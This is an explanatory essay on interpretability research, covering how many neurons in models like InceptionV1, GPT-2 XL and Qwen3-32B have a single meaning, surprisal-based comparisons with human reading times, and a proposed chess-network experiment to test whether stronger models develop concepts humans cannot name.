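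A neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata thinks it detects V shapes. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that a neuron of this kind also responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face, which is consistent with it detecting pointed shapes rather than animals.

The same article shows how much such results depend on the researchers. In 2023 Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. Based on a random sample of 500, he now estimates that about 70% have one main meaning. The model hadn't changed, so the difference must come from better tools, more careful study or a looser standard. Comparing models is therefore of little use unless researchers apply the same tools and standard to each.

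This also complicates the comparison of GPT-2 XL's 70% with Qwen3-32B's 90%, because the first figure counts neurons and the second counts poles. If each pole independently has a 90% chance of having one job, both poles will have one job each in only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of neurons, and even then the two jobs may differ. The remaining gap fits the rising part of Olah's curve, but it could easily come from differences in method.

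A neuron can have a single function that has no name. One of Cammarata's examples is a neuron for the sense of righteousness people feel when a bargain works better than the expensive alternative. English has no word for this feeling, but a short phrase describes it, so it is an unnamed concept. Cammarata also found more than a hundred neurons in InceptionV1 that detect a pose shared by dogs, cars and other objects. As far as he knows, nobody had noticed them before.

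Cammarata says that bigger models have narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise. But a narrower concept is less likely to have its own word. As models grow, their neurons might become easier to explain even though fewer of them match existing terms. Olah's curve could then keep rising while the number of unnamed concepts increased.

We can't learn much from the audit about concepts that resist description. Someone has to describe a pole's job before the pole counts as understood, so any concepts that are new but teachable, or ungraspable, would probably be among the 2–4% of poles that nobody yet understands. In a network with a million neurons, that would be 40,000 to 80,000 poles. Some may only need a better explanation. Cammarata describes a neuron that seemed to respond to a random mixture of "pr", coded web addresses and Bengali. When he decoded the addresses and translated the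 Bengali, he found "pr" words there too.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who worked on the Othello study, thinks the essay's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose. Several of its examples still look to him like mixtures of meanings, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. He also doubts that explaining neurons one at a time can guarantee a complete picture, because they may do something different in combination. A network's unfamiliar concepts could be patterns across many neurons that each have a simple role, just as a face in a photograph is a pattern across many dots that each have one colour.

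### Larger models and human readers

Researchers can also look for a trend by comparing models' predictions with people's behaviour. People read unexpected words more slowly. Researchers measure how unexpected a word is by its surprisal, −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability a model gives it. A word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, and one with a probability of 1/64 has 6 bits.

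In 2023 Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler found that surprisal from larger models matched human reading times less well, even though those models predicted text better. One reason was that larger models predicted names too well. If a model has seen a scientist's full name thousands of times, it may give the surname a probability of 1/2 after the first name, while a reader who has never heard of the scientist slows down. The model has learned more facts than the reader, but both have the concept of a surname.

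Later work suggests that size alone isn't the cause. Oh and Schuler found that most of the larger models they studied matched readers best after training on about two billion words and word fragments, and matched them less well after that. In 2025 Tatsuki Kuribayashi and colleagues found that when they took predictions from models' inner layers instead of the last one, larger models matched human reading as well as smaller ones or better. The original trend therefore seems to mostly reflect what models output after long training, and is poor evidence that their concepts become more alien.

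### Separating ability, size and breadth

Newer language models are usually more capable, larger and trained on more subjects than earlier ones. Any of these changes could enlarge the part of a model that researchers can't name. A larger network has room for narrower distinctions, and one trained on more subjects has concepts from specialised fields, which a particular researcher may not recognise even if they have names. Only an effect of ability itself would support the falling part of Olah's curve.

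Researchers could separate the three by training networks on board games, where strength is easy to measure.

| What differs | What stays the same | How to arrange it |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | Size and range of games | Train identical networks on chess to different strengths |
| Size | Strength and range of games | Train a small network until it plays as well as a large one |
| Breadth | Size and strength at chess | Train one network on chess alone and another on chess, shogi and Go |

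The networks in the first comparison should range from amateur strength to well above the world champion's. They should all play without search, so that none is stronger just because it looks further ahead. Researchers can make some of the weak networks by stopping training early, but then strength and amount of training vary together. They should make others by training them for as long as the strong ones, but on games between weaker players. If the unnamed part grows with strength whichever way the weak networks are made, the amount of training can't be the whole explanation.

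Researchers could train an autoencoder for each network, all with the same number of features, and ask chess experts to describe each feature in a sentence or two. The experts shouldn't know which network a feature came from. A description would count only if another player could use it to predict which new positions activate the feature. The researchers could then run each network on its describable features alone and see how much strength it loses.

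Suppose that restricting a network to its describable features lowers its rating from 2,000 to 1,900, while the same restriction lowers a stronger network's rating from 3,200 to 2,600. Under the standard rating formula, the weaker network would then score about 36% against its full version, and the stronger one about 3%. The best human players are rated around 2,850, so with only describable features the stronger network would play like a grandmaster but not better than every human. As a check, the researchers should also remove random sets of features that account for the same share of the variance. If that lowered the ratings as much, the loss would have little to do with whether people could describe the features.

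The saved versions of AlphaZero provide part of the first comparison, since they have the same size and play the same game. Many familiar chess concepts became easier to read from the network as it grew stronger, which fits the rising part of the curve. But the probes used to read them tracked only concepts that players already had, so they couldn't show whether the rest of the network was moving further from human concepts.

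If the unnamed part grew only with size, a small superhuman system might be no harder to understand than a small amateur one. If it grew with breadth, a team of specialists might recognise much of what a single researcher couldn't. If it grew with strength among networks of equal size, mainly above the human level, that would be direct evidence for the falling part of Olah's curve. Researchers would still need to try teaching the unnamed features to players to find out whether people can't understand these features or just can't describe them briefly.
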